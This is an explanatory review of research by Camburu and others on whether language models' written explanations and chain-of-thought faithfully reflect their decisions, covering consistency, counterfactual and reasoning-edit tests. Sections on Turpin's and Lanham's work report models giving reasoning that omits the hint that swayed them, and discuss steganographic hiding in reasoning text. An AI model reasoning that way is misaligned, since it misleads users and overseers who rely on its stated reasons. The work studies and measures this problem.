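# Oana-Maria Camburu on whether chain-of-thought faithfully reflects how language models reason

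## Early work from 2018: plausible, consistent and faithful explanations

Oana-Maria Camburu is a computer scientist who studies the explanations that AI models write for their own answers. She did her doctorate at Oxford, was a research fellow at University College London, and is now an assistant professor at Imperial College London. Much of her work since 2018 has been about whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the reasons that produced it.

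Most people now encounter that question in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain-of-thought. In her early papers, Camburu used the term natural language explanation, meaning an explanation in ordinary sentences rather than highlighted words or image regions. By her 2025 talk at King's College London, *Thoughts You Can Trust?*, she was using the two terms interchangeably. The networks in the early papers were tiny by present standards and their scores are outdated, but the distinctions those papers drew still matter.

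The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Camburu's group added consistency, which is easier to test. A model's explanations are consistent if they do not contradict one another across related inputs.

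An explanation can be plausible and consistent without being faithful. Suppose a model has to decide whether "A man is eating lunch" contradicts "A man is sleeping". It answers that it does, and explains that nobody can eat and sleep at the same time. The explanation is convincing, and the model never writes anything that conflicts with it. But suppose the model based its answer on the word "sleeping", which appeared mostly in contradictory pairs during training, and would have answered the same way whatever the first sentence was. The explanation is then unfaithful, because its reasoning played no part in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg thought explanations like this could be the worst case in practice. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

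### e-SNLI and the two orders of answer and explanation

The sentence task in that example is a real one. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and a model must pick one of three labels:

- entailment, if the hypothesis follows from the premise
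- contradiction, if the premise rules the hypothesis out
- neutral, if neither holds

Earlier researchers had shown that this shortcut exists. A model that sees only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right, because words like "sleeping" and "nobody" hint at the label.

Camburu and colleagues paid 6,325 crowd workers to explain why each label was correct. One worker, given a premise about an adult holding a stick and a hypothesis about an adult walking away empty-handed, explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. Workers had to highlight the words that mattered, then use at least half of them in the explanation. Software blocked very short answers and copies of the input, and the team sent back the 11% of explanations that merely restated the premise and hypothesis to be rewritten. The team also graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and found that 9.6% were wrong.

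These explanations give the reasons a label is right. They cannot show how a network arrives at that label because, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, people cannot supply examples of faithful explanations for a model whose workings they do not understand. So training on e-SNLI rewards a model for writing what a person would write, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The team then built models that produce the answer and the explanation in either order. In predict-then-explain, a network turns the two sentences into a list of numbers, a classifier picks a label from those numbers, and a text generator writes a justification from the same numbers and the chosen label. In explain-then-predict, a generator writes the explanation first, and a second network, which the team trained separately, picks the label from that explanation alone. The second network can do this because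 e-SNLI explanations nearly always indicate which label they support. A network given only the explanation recovered the label 96.83% of the time.

| Model | Correct labels | Correct explanations, where the label was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 84.01% | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

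(Attention is a mechanism that lets the generator look back at individual words of the input while it writes.)

Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points and gave much better explanations. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the order itself, because the team chose the predict-then-explain model's settings for label accuracy alone and the explain-then-predict models' settings for the quality of the generated text. The explanation scores are also based on the first 100 test examples, graded by hand. None of the figures in the table measures faithfulness. The graders judged whether an explanation gave a correct argument for the label, which Camburu (2020), in her doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, calls correctness and explicitly separates from faithfulness.

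The case for faithfulness rests on the design instead. In predict-then-explain, as Camburu noted in the thesis, the text generator has no access to the inner workings of the classifier. It has to justify a label that arrives from elsewhere. Reversing the order was her way of raising the chance of a faithful explanation, since the second network sees nothing except the explanation and the label therefore has to depend on it. (The 2018 paper had argued more loosely that explaining first is the more natural way to solve the task, and that it gives more reason to trust a correct label.)

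That guarantee covers only the last step. The first network could still detect "sleeping" in the hypothesis and begin a sentence with "One cannot", and the second could predict "contradiction" from that phrasing, regardless of the content. Camburu and Akata acknowledged this problem in *Natural-XAI*, a tutorial at the 2021 ICML machine learning conference. While presenting another group's model, they said that if the form of an explanation is enough to predict the label, that probably undermines faithfulness.

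Explain-then-predict follows the same order as what researchers later called chain-of-thought, but the argument for that order is weaker for modern language models. The second network of 2018 had to rely on the explanation because it did not receive the original question. A modern model still has the question in its input when it answers, so it can ignore the reasoning it has just written. Turpin and colleagues later found that reasoning written before the answer can mislead.

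### Searching for contradictions

If nobody can observe faithfulness directly, one option is to look for signs that it is missing. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2020, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for cases where a model contradicts its own explanations. They tested the best of the e-SNLI models, explain-then-predict with attention.

The obvious way to search is to alter the input and see whether the explanation flips. Their method runs backwards from there. It starts with the contradiction it wants and looks for an input that will produce it:

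1. Train a "reverse" network that takes a premise and an explanation and reconstructs the hypothesis that could have led to them.
2. Take an explanation that the model has written and generate statements that contradict it. One rule deletes "not". Another moves the content into a sentence pattern belonging to a different label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
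3. Give each contradicting statement to the reverse network, with the premise unchanged, and get back a new hypothesis.
4. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis.
5. Count a success if the new explanation exactly matches one of the contradicting statements.

One premise in the test set describes a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the model predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. The search produced a simpler hypothesis, "The guy is outside." For this one, the model predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

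The search found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations from 9,824 test examples. Many pairs contained the same two explanations reached through different hypotheses, and removing these duplicates left 540. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic (most of the others repeated a word, as in a kid "riding a helmet with a helmet"). Applying that percentage to the 540 pairs gives about 443, or 4.51% of the number of test examples.

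That percentage is best read as a lower bound, because Step 5 requires an exact match and so misses contradictions worded slightly differently, and because the reverse network reproduced the original hypothesis only about a third of the time. Someone who just read a sample of the model's output would have found even fewer contradictions and judged it consistent. In her thesis, Camburu describes checking the first 50 test examples, then a sample of 20 explanations mentioning women, then all 16 mentioning snowboarding, and finding no contradictions. She also swapped "bird" and "swan" between premise and hypothesis, and the model correctly explained that a swan is a bird but not all birds are swans.

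In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023), Jang, Majumder, Camburu and colleagues built a faster search for contradictions. On a newer model, it found them for 12.88% of e-SNLI test examples, compared with 2.19% for the old method. They also showed that models with better-rated explanations do not necessarily contradict themselves less. Adding relevant background facts to the input reduced the contradictions, but only to 11.45% on that model.

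### What a contradiction proves

When a model gives two explanations that contradict each other about the same premise, at least one of them is false. Either an explanation is unfaithful and misdescribes how the model made its decision, or the model relied on something false, which makes its decision process faulty. Both may be the case, and the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

Camburu and colleagues illustrated how contradictory explanations can both be faithful with a model that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. Asked whether there is an animal in the picture, it answers yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether there is a Husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. The network may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second, in which case both explanations would be faithful and the fault would lie in its image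 recognition.

They did not try to sort their 443 pairs into the two kinds of fault. The snowboarding pair can be partly sorted, because in that model the label depends only on the explanation. The sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside" led to the label "contradiction", so the model did use the stated reason at the last step, and the reason was bad. We don't know why the first network wrote that sentence, so the explanation could still be unfaithful at that earlier step.

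Explanations may still be unfaithful when a search finds no contradictions. The search may be too weak, as the failed manual checks show. Even a perfect search would not be enough, because a false account of a decision can be just as stable as a true one. The model that reacts to "sleeping" and always offers the same sensible remark about eating and sleeping would pass every consistency test. Jacovi and Goldberg described a similar asymmetry for any test that compares explanations across similar inputs. One bad case can count against faithfulness, but establishing faithfulness would take a very large number of good cases, perhaps the whole space of inputs.

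They also objected that we learn little from another demonstration that a method is not perfectly faithful, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and a determined search will nearly always find some failure. That objection applies here too. They wanted graded measures of how faithful explanations are, for which models and on which inputs. The 4.51% figure isn't quite such a measure, because it counts the contradictions a deliberate search could provoke, and we can infer little from it about how often the model contradicts itself in normal use.

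### Trust in explanations, 2020 to 2022

In her thesis, dated early 2020, Camburu warned that unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust an unreliable model or distrust a reliable one. She presented the contradiction search as a step towards verifying faithfulness, and wrote in the conclusion that the problem remained open.

Camburu still gave plausible explanations some weight as evidence. On a slide in the 2021 tutorial, she and Akata wrote that plausibility is not faithfulness, but that for models which explain themselves, plausibility "may fairly lead to higher trustworthiness". They cited an experiment from the e-SNLI paper. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of the first 100 test labels right by exploiting giveaway words, while a similar network that had to write explanations from the hypothesis alone got only about 7 right. Shortcuts that work for labels mostly fail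 for explanations, so a model that explains well has probably learned something beyond the shortcuts.

This argument is reasonable, but weaker than the tenfold gap makes it seem. These networks struggled to write correct explanations in any case. The predict-then-explain model, which had both sentences available, produced only about 28 on the same 100 examples. The larger difficulty, which Camburu and Akata put first among the challenges for the field, is that a network can learn to write correct explanations and still not use what it has learned when it picks the label. They described consistency as a proxy for faithfulness, but checking for it can only reveal problems, not establish that a model's explanations are faithful.

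Camburu's emphasis had shifted slightly by May 2022, when she said in a talk at Imperial, *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations*, that contradictions come mostly from a lack of common sense. This explanation attributes them more to what models have failed to learn than to false reporting. She also listed faithfulness among the future directions, including better evaluation and better architectures. Within a year, *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced the counterfactual test, which changes the input and checks whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer.

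## Tests of whether explanations name what changed the answer, 2023 to 2024

Nobody can observe a network's real reasons for an answer. The counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, by Pepa Atanasova, Camburu and four colleagues, gets around this by adding a word to the input. If the added word changes the answer, it mattered, and an explanation of the new answer should mention it.

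In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony. For the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit", the model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", which is sensible because the suit in the premise is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person." It doesn't mention colour, so the test counts it as unfaithful.

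### Planting words in the input

The team chose the words in two ways. The simple way was to put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, using WordNet, a large database of English words. The other way used a second language model as an editor. To train it, the team hid up to three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the editor restore them given the label that the model under test had predicted. At test time, they gave the editor a label that the model had not predicted, and it proposed words to fit that label. With both methods, the team tried four random positions in each input and four candidates at each position.

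An answer counts as changed if the model's top label changes. The new explanation counts as mentioning the inserted words if at least one of them appears in it. Software searched for the words themselves and would have missed paraphrases, so one author read 800 cases and found none.

All the models were versions of T5-base, a small pretrained text model. The team trained it in four set-ups, which differed in whether one network or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was conditioned on the predicted label. Besides e-SNLI, they used CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with three options each, and ComVE, in which a model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. The table gives the share of test inputs for which the search found an unfaithful explanation, using the highest figure among the four set-ups.

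| Dataset | Random words | Trained editor | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 23.46% | 27.39% | 37.04% |
| CoS-E | 41.60% | 46.38% | 59.04% |
| ComVE | 31.10% | 39.50% | 51.90% |

Like the contradiction counts of 2019, these percentages depend on how hard the researchers looked. They made many tries on each input, and more tries could have raised the figures. Atanasova and colleagues warned against reading the percentages as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

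Random words changed the answer less often than the editor's words did, but when they did change it, explanations usually omitted them at a higher rate. The authors guess that the random words were rare in the datasets. If so, some of the omissions may come from vocabulary, because a small model trained on e-SNLI will seldom write "semi-formal" in an explanation, even if the word changed its answer.

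The results are also relevant to the 2018 argument for explaining before answering. In the set-up closest to the 2018 design, one network wrote the explanation and a separate one answered. With both insertion methods combined, this set-up did slightly worse than a single joint network on e-SNLI and ComVE, and eight points worse on CoS-E. However, its answering network also received the original input, which the 2018 one did not.

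### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The paper's input reconstruction test starts from the explanation. If the stated reasons led to the answer, they should be enough to produce it again, so the team built a new input from each explanation and ran the model on it. A different answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

The way the test builds a new input from an explanation depends on the dataset. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", and the test uses X and Y as the new premise and hypothesis if each contains a subject and a verb. This worked for 39% to 45% of the test inputs. In ComVE, where the model picks the nonsensical sentence from a pair, the explanation replaces the sensible sentence, and the model should still pick the same nonsensical one. The researchers couldn't find a workable rule for CoS-E.

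One model had to pick the nonsensical sentence from "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks". It correctly picked the one about monkeys and explained that monkeys have short necks. When the choice was then between "Monkeys have short necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it picked the first as nonsensical and explained that monkeys have long necks.

The test found unfaithful explanations for 7.7% to 9.7% of e-SNLI inputs, depending on the set-up, and for 22.7% to 40.3% of ComVE inputs. Part of that gap arises because the e-SNLI figures are shares of all test inputs, including the majority that the templates could not rebuild. Among the e-SNLI inputs that the templates could rebuild, the rate was about 17% to 24%.

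A changed answer is arguably weaker evidence here than in the counterfactual test. "Ointment is not used to scrape a knee" is a reasonable explanation but a strange sentence to find in a ComVE pair, and that strangeness may have changed the model's answer.

### What failing and passing show

Atanasova and colleagues stressed that failing their tests shows that an explanation is unfaithful, but that a model could pass every time and still write unfaithful explanations. The counterfactual test checks only for the reasons it inserts, so an explanation could mention "blue" and still misstate everything else about the decision.

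When an explanation fails the test by omitting the inserted word, the word might have shifted the model's focus to another part of the sentence, and the explanation might correctly report that part. The authors expected such cases to be rare, and held that the explanation should still mention the word, because inserting it changed the answer. They also acknowledged that no explanation lists every factor, so one that omits the inserted word may still be accurate about others. A failure therefore shows that the explanation left out something that changed the answer.

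### From yes or no to a correlation

A year later, Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, identified two faults in the counterfactual test.

A model can always pass a test of whether its explanation mentions an inserted word by copying the whole input into the explanation. But the reader then learns nothing about which words affected the answer. A useful explanation has to mention what made a difference and leave out what didn't.

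The test also counts only changes in the top label. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may flip the answer and be counted, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% leaves the answer the same and isn't counted, even though the shift is 24 times as large.

Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), starts by measuring how far an insertion moves the model's probabilities. Call the probabilities of the labels $P$ before the insertion and $Q$ after it. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes:

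$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The measure is 0 if the probabilities did not change and 1 if all the probability moved to labels that had none before. In a task with two labels, the shifts above come to 0.02 and 0.48.

In one example, the text is "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny." The insertion changes "horses" to "joyous horses".

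| Label | Before | After | Change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| Neutral | 75.0% | 4.9% | 70.1 |
| Contradiction | 23.6% | 94.4% | 70.8 |

The changes add up to 140.9 points, and half of that is about 70, so the distance is 0.70. The model's explanation went from "The horses could be scrawny or not" to "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This is bad reasoning, since a happy horse can be thin, but the explanation mentions the word that changed the answer, which is all the test checks.

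The CCT is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Write $T_i$ for the distance on insertion $i$, and set $M_i$ to 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. Bars mark averages:

$$\mathrm{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (T_i-\bar T)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (T_i-\bar T)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}}$$

Because $M_i$ takes only two values, the same quantity has a form that is easier to read:

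$$\mathrm{CCT} = \frac{\bar T_{\text{mentioned}}-\bar T_{\text{omitted}}}{s_T}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of insertions that the explanations mention, and $s_T$ is the standard deviation of the distances. The score is positive only if the mentioned words moved the probabilities more, on average, than the omitted ones.

Copying the input does not help a model on the CCT. If a model mentions every word, there are no omitted words to compare with, and if it mentions words at random, it should score about zero. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) later proved more generally, in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, that a model whose mentions carry no information about what mattered can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test but can expect no more than zero on the CCT.

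### Results on Llama 2

The 2024 experiments used Llama 2, a family of open language models from Meta, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The models were pretrained versions, without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Each prompt contained 20 solved examples with human-written explanations. The researchers inserted only random words, with 20 candidates at each of four positions, and used a chat version of the 70B model to filter out the least natural 80%.

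They replaced CoS-E with ECQA, which has five options per question and longer explanations of why the right option is correct and the others are not. Each cell below gives the CCT score, followed by the share of explanations that are unfaithful under the old test.

| Model and order | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, predict-then-explain | 0.245 (32.5%) | 0.047 (30.4%) | 0.040 (81.3%) |
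| 7B, explain-then-predict | 0.141 (43.5%) | 0.065 (31.7%) | 0.125 (78.7%) |
| 13B, predict-then-explain | 0.227 (39.4%) | 0.055 (28.6%) | 0.036 (82.0%) |
| 13B, explain-then-predict | 0.189 (45.5%) | 0.036 (30.2%) | 0.201 (78.4%) |
| 70B, predict-then-explain | 0.411 (29.3%) | 0.083 (24.1%) | 0.172 (70.0%) |
| 70B, explain-then-predict | 0.304 (37.2%) | 0.038 (28.8%) | 0.238 (69.2%) |

(The percentages are shares of the cases where the answer changed, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 table, which counts all test inputs.)

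ECQA scores best in every row on the old test but close to zero on the CCT, because its explanations repeat much of the question, a mild and unintended version of copying everything. Asked where one would find "elaborate fish for sale", the 70B model used the word "elaborate" five times in its explanation, once for each option, although inserting the word had changed the probabilities by less than 0.01.

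The opposite case occurs in ComVE. Inserting "singing" before "forest" in a sentence about a fox moved the probabilities by 0.30 without changing the answer, and the explanation was "Fish cannot run." The old test ignores this case, while the CCT counts "singing" as an impactful word that the explanation didn't mention.

The best score in the table, 0.411, still indicates a fairly weak relationship. Squaring it gives 0.17, so whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about a sixth of the variation in how much the word mattered. A score of 1 is usually unattainable, though, because a yes-or-no measure of mentions can't exactly match effects that vary by degree.

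### What the order means for chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought uses the explain-then-predict order, which these results give no general reason to prefer. Explaining after the answer scored higher on e-SNLI at all three model sizes, while explaining first scored higher on ComVE. Reasons written before the answer can influence it, but they may still omit other factors that affected the answer.

The two orders are not fully comparable. Explaining first cut the 70B model's accuracy on e-SNLI from 85.5% to 74.9%. It also changes what the distance measures, because the model's probabilities depend on the explanation it has just written. An inserted word can shift the answer by changing the explanation's wording. Siegel and colleagues (2025) also found that models tend to be more confident in their answers after explaining.

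Newer models show a more consistent pattern, at least with images. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which lists a grant to Camburu in its acknowledgments, adapts both tests to eight models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers used image-editing software to remove one object from each picture and checked whether the explanations mentioned it. Explanations given after the answer scored higher than chain-of-thought on the correlational test in all 16 comparisons, averaging 0.303 against 0.200 on one dataset and 0.264 against 0.129 on the other. The gap barely shrank when the researchers kept only the pictures on which both orders gave the same answer.

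Every model scored between 0.858 and 0.960 on the yes-or-no test, so it hardly separated them. Removing an object rarely changed the answer, and this version of the test counts every unchanged answer as a pass.

Chain-of-thought may do worse partly because of its length. The 2025 paper found that the CCT favours concise explanations when few insertions matter, which is one reason Siegel and colleagues proposed two further metrics, the phi-CCT and F-AUROC.

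### Limits of word insertion

The CCT has most of the old test's restrictions. The 2024 experiments inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, some of which made little sense in context. Software searched each explanation for the inserted word or another form with the same stem, so a synonym counted as an omission, and an illogical explanation could score well if it contained the right words. Siegel and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model trained to score well could learn to write explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs.

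A more basic limit is that the T5 and Llama 2 models, like those of 2018, imitated explanations written by people, and the style of those explanations also affects the score. CoS-E and ECQA take their questions from the same collection, but their explanations differ greatly in length, so ECQA's low scores may result as much from the instructions its annotators received as from Llama 2.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to check such tests against known answers. In one task, they edited one copy of a model to treat a singer as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but an explanation faithful for one is unfaithful for the other. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and random scoring would do this half the time.

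The random-word version of the counterfactual test never scored the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one on any of four tasks. This result makes the test look worse than it is, because a yes-or-no test can easily give both explanations the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. Graded versions of four other tests did much better than their yes-or-no versions, though many still scored near chance. Zaman and Srivastava did not include the CCT, which gives one score for a whole dataset and so can't rank two explanations of a single answer.

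Other researchers have moved away from matching single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, worked with the high-level concepts in a question, because explanations usually cite those. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation helps other models predict what that model will do on related inputs. For the best-performing models, the explanation corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without it.

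## How the work relates to Turpin, Lanham, and Parcalabescu and Frank

The counterfactual test appeared in May 2023, the same month that Miles Turpin and three colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Atanasova and Camburu had worked with small networks that imitated human explanations, whereas Turpin's team tested two much larger commercial chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which reasoned step by step before answering. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats Camburu's papers of 2018 and 2019 as forerunners of this research.

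### Biased prompts

Turpin and colleagues added something to each prompt that favoured a particular answer but was irrelevant to the question. In one version, the prompt contained solved examples in which the correct option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. A third kind of addition encouraged answers based on stereotypes. They counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the addition changed the answer and the reasoning did not mention the addition.

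Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the method with a toy question, whether 3! (1 × 2 × 3) equals (A) 3 or (B) 6. Without a hint, the model multiplies the numbers and picks (B). When the user suggests (A), the model writes that 3! = 3 and picks (A). The hint has changed the reasoning as well as the answer, so someone who reads only the reasoning will see an arithmetic mistake but not that the hint caused it.

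The experiments used 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, with 330 questions per task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They also report that when the correct option was always in the same position, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and that models biased towards wrong answers wrote detailed arguments for them.

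Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the pattern in the examples, in which case we shouldn't expect it to mention the pattern. This is a fair point about honesty, since a network can pick up a regularity that it cannot put into words. But faithfulness is about accuracy, and an explanation that leaves out the main cause of a wrong answer is inaccurate even if the model could not have given a better one.

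In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned explicit cues, such as a mark next to the correct answer, in their reasoning more often than other models did. But they rarely mentioned the subtle cue of the correct answer always coming first. Barez and colleagues report that even when researchers put an answer directly into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025, acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time.

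### Edited reasoning

In July 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took a different approach and edited the reasoning instead of the question. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, and altered the samples in four ways:

- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer already matches the final one, the remaining sentences made no difference.
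- **Mistakes.** A second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continued from there. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably ignoring its reasoning.
- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy still improves, the benefit comes from the extra computation and not from anything in the text.
- **Paraphrase.** Another model, which could not see the question, reworded the reasoning. If accuracy drops, the exact wording may carry information that a human reader would miss.

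In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and chose the correct option, 7.2%. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the model was following the edited reasoning.

The team scored the first two tests by plotting how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning remained, then measuring the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the reasoning.

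| Task | Truncation score | Mistakes score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
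| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. Greater reliance on the reasoning did not always bring a larger gain in accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest scores for reliance, but the reasoning improved accuracy there by only one point, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag.

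Filler never improved accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly reduced it. Both results suggest that when the reasoning helped, it helped through its content.

The team then compared answers with and without reasoning across models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models smaller than 13 billion mostly changed theirs less often, probably because they could not yet use the reasoning. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, the reasoning mattered less for larger models and for easier sums.

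Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, which is more than their experiment supports. A model that can add two numbers will give the same answer with or without written working. This shows that the working was unnecessary, not that it was unfaithful. They acknowledged that reasoning produced after a model has settled on its answer can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way of knowing the model's real reasoning process.

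### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

In 2024, Siegel, Camburu and colleagues separated two questions that this research had been running together. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness is whether the answer depends on the reasoning text. Only text that comes before the answer can be causally faithful, but an explanation written afterwards can still describe the decision accurately. (The main text of the 2024 paper treats causal faithfulness as an extra requirement on top of explanatory faithfulness. Its appendix treats them as complementary, and that is the more useful reading.)

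Reasoning can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful, and vice versa. In the toy example, the model's choice of (A) may depend entirely on the line "3! = 3", even though that line doesn't reveal the user's hint. The reasoning would then be causally faithful only. A large model that can add 264 and 964 without written working might still write down the steps it actually used, which would make its reasoning explanatorily faithful but not causally faithful.

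The 2024 paper gives two reasons for measuring them separately. One is that capable models may not need written reasoning, and may solve more tasks without it as they improve. Lanham and colleagues found that it raised accuracy only slightly outside mathematics. If researchers measured only dependence, a model would score badly on every question it could answer without written reasoning, however accurate its explanations were.

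The other is that an answer can depend on text whose plain meaning is misleading. During training, a model's use of words could drift from ordinary usage, or the model could learn to hide information in its phrasing (steganography). Cutting or corrupting such text would change the answer, so the text would look causally faithful, but a person reading it would learn little about the decision. The paraphrasing test checked for information hidden in phrasing and found no sign of it. But that result comes from one model in 2023, and the worry is mostly about what later training might produce.

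Researchers have not applied the two labels consistently. In their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues list both Turpin and Lanham under causal faithfulness. Lanham's experiments clearly belong there, but Turpin's method closely resembles the counterfactual test, with a biasing feature in place of an inserted word. It does not change the reasoning text, so it cannot show whether the answer depends on that text. Perhaps Siegel and colleagues put Turpin there because the explanations Turpin studied came before the answer.

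Two years later, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), which Camburu co-wrote, cited Turpin under causal faithfulness and, in the next sentence, among the counterfactual tests used to study explanatory faithfulness. It also reclassified Lanham's work as explanatory, although elsewhere it describes those experiments as testing whether answers depend on the stated reasoning. Classifying the studies by method is clearer, and makes Turpin's explanatory and Lanham's causal. Turpin's results then support those of Camburu's group, while Lanham's finding about model size is not directly comparable with either.

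### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests change what goes into a model and compare what comes out, without examining how the explanation relates to the computation behind the answer. What they measure is therefore self-consistency, meaning agreement among the model's outputs. (This is broader than consistency in Camburu's 2019 sense, which was about explanations that contradict each other.)

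Parcalabescu and Frank argue that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use different internal pathways for its answers and its explanations, and still learn to keep the two consistent. They compare existing tests to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, hoping for a contradiction, and a test of the model's inner workings to a lie detector, which relies on signals that a suspect can't easily suppress.

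They also ran the tests side by side on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. The table shows some of their results on e-SNLI, as the percentage of cases each test counted as faithful.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual test | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Biased prompts (Turpin) | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Truncation (Lanham) | 53 | 27 | 0 |
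| Mistakes (Lanham) | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Filler (Lanham) | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Paraphrase (Lanham) | 47 | 71 | 100 |

Some of the tests could still measure faithfulness even though they disagree, because a biased prompt and a truncated chain-of-thought test different properties, and a model can reasonably do well on one and badly on the other. The GPT-2 column does show a flaw, however. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, gave the same answers whatever the researchers edited. An unchanged answer counts as a pass in two of the tests and a failure in three others, so GPT-2 received both perfect scores and zeros for the same behavior.

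### How CC-SHAP works

As an alternative, Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. They are clear that it still measures self-consistency, but they consider it a step closer to the model's inner workings. It has four steps:

1. Mask random parts of the input and record how the probability of the answer changes. The average effect of including a given token is its Shapley value, $\phi_j$, a quantity from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.
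2. Divide each value by the total size of all the values, so that the result shows the token's share of the influence:

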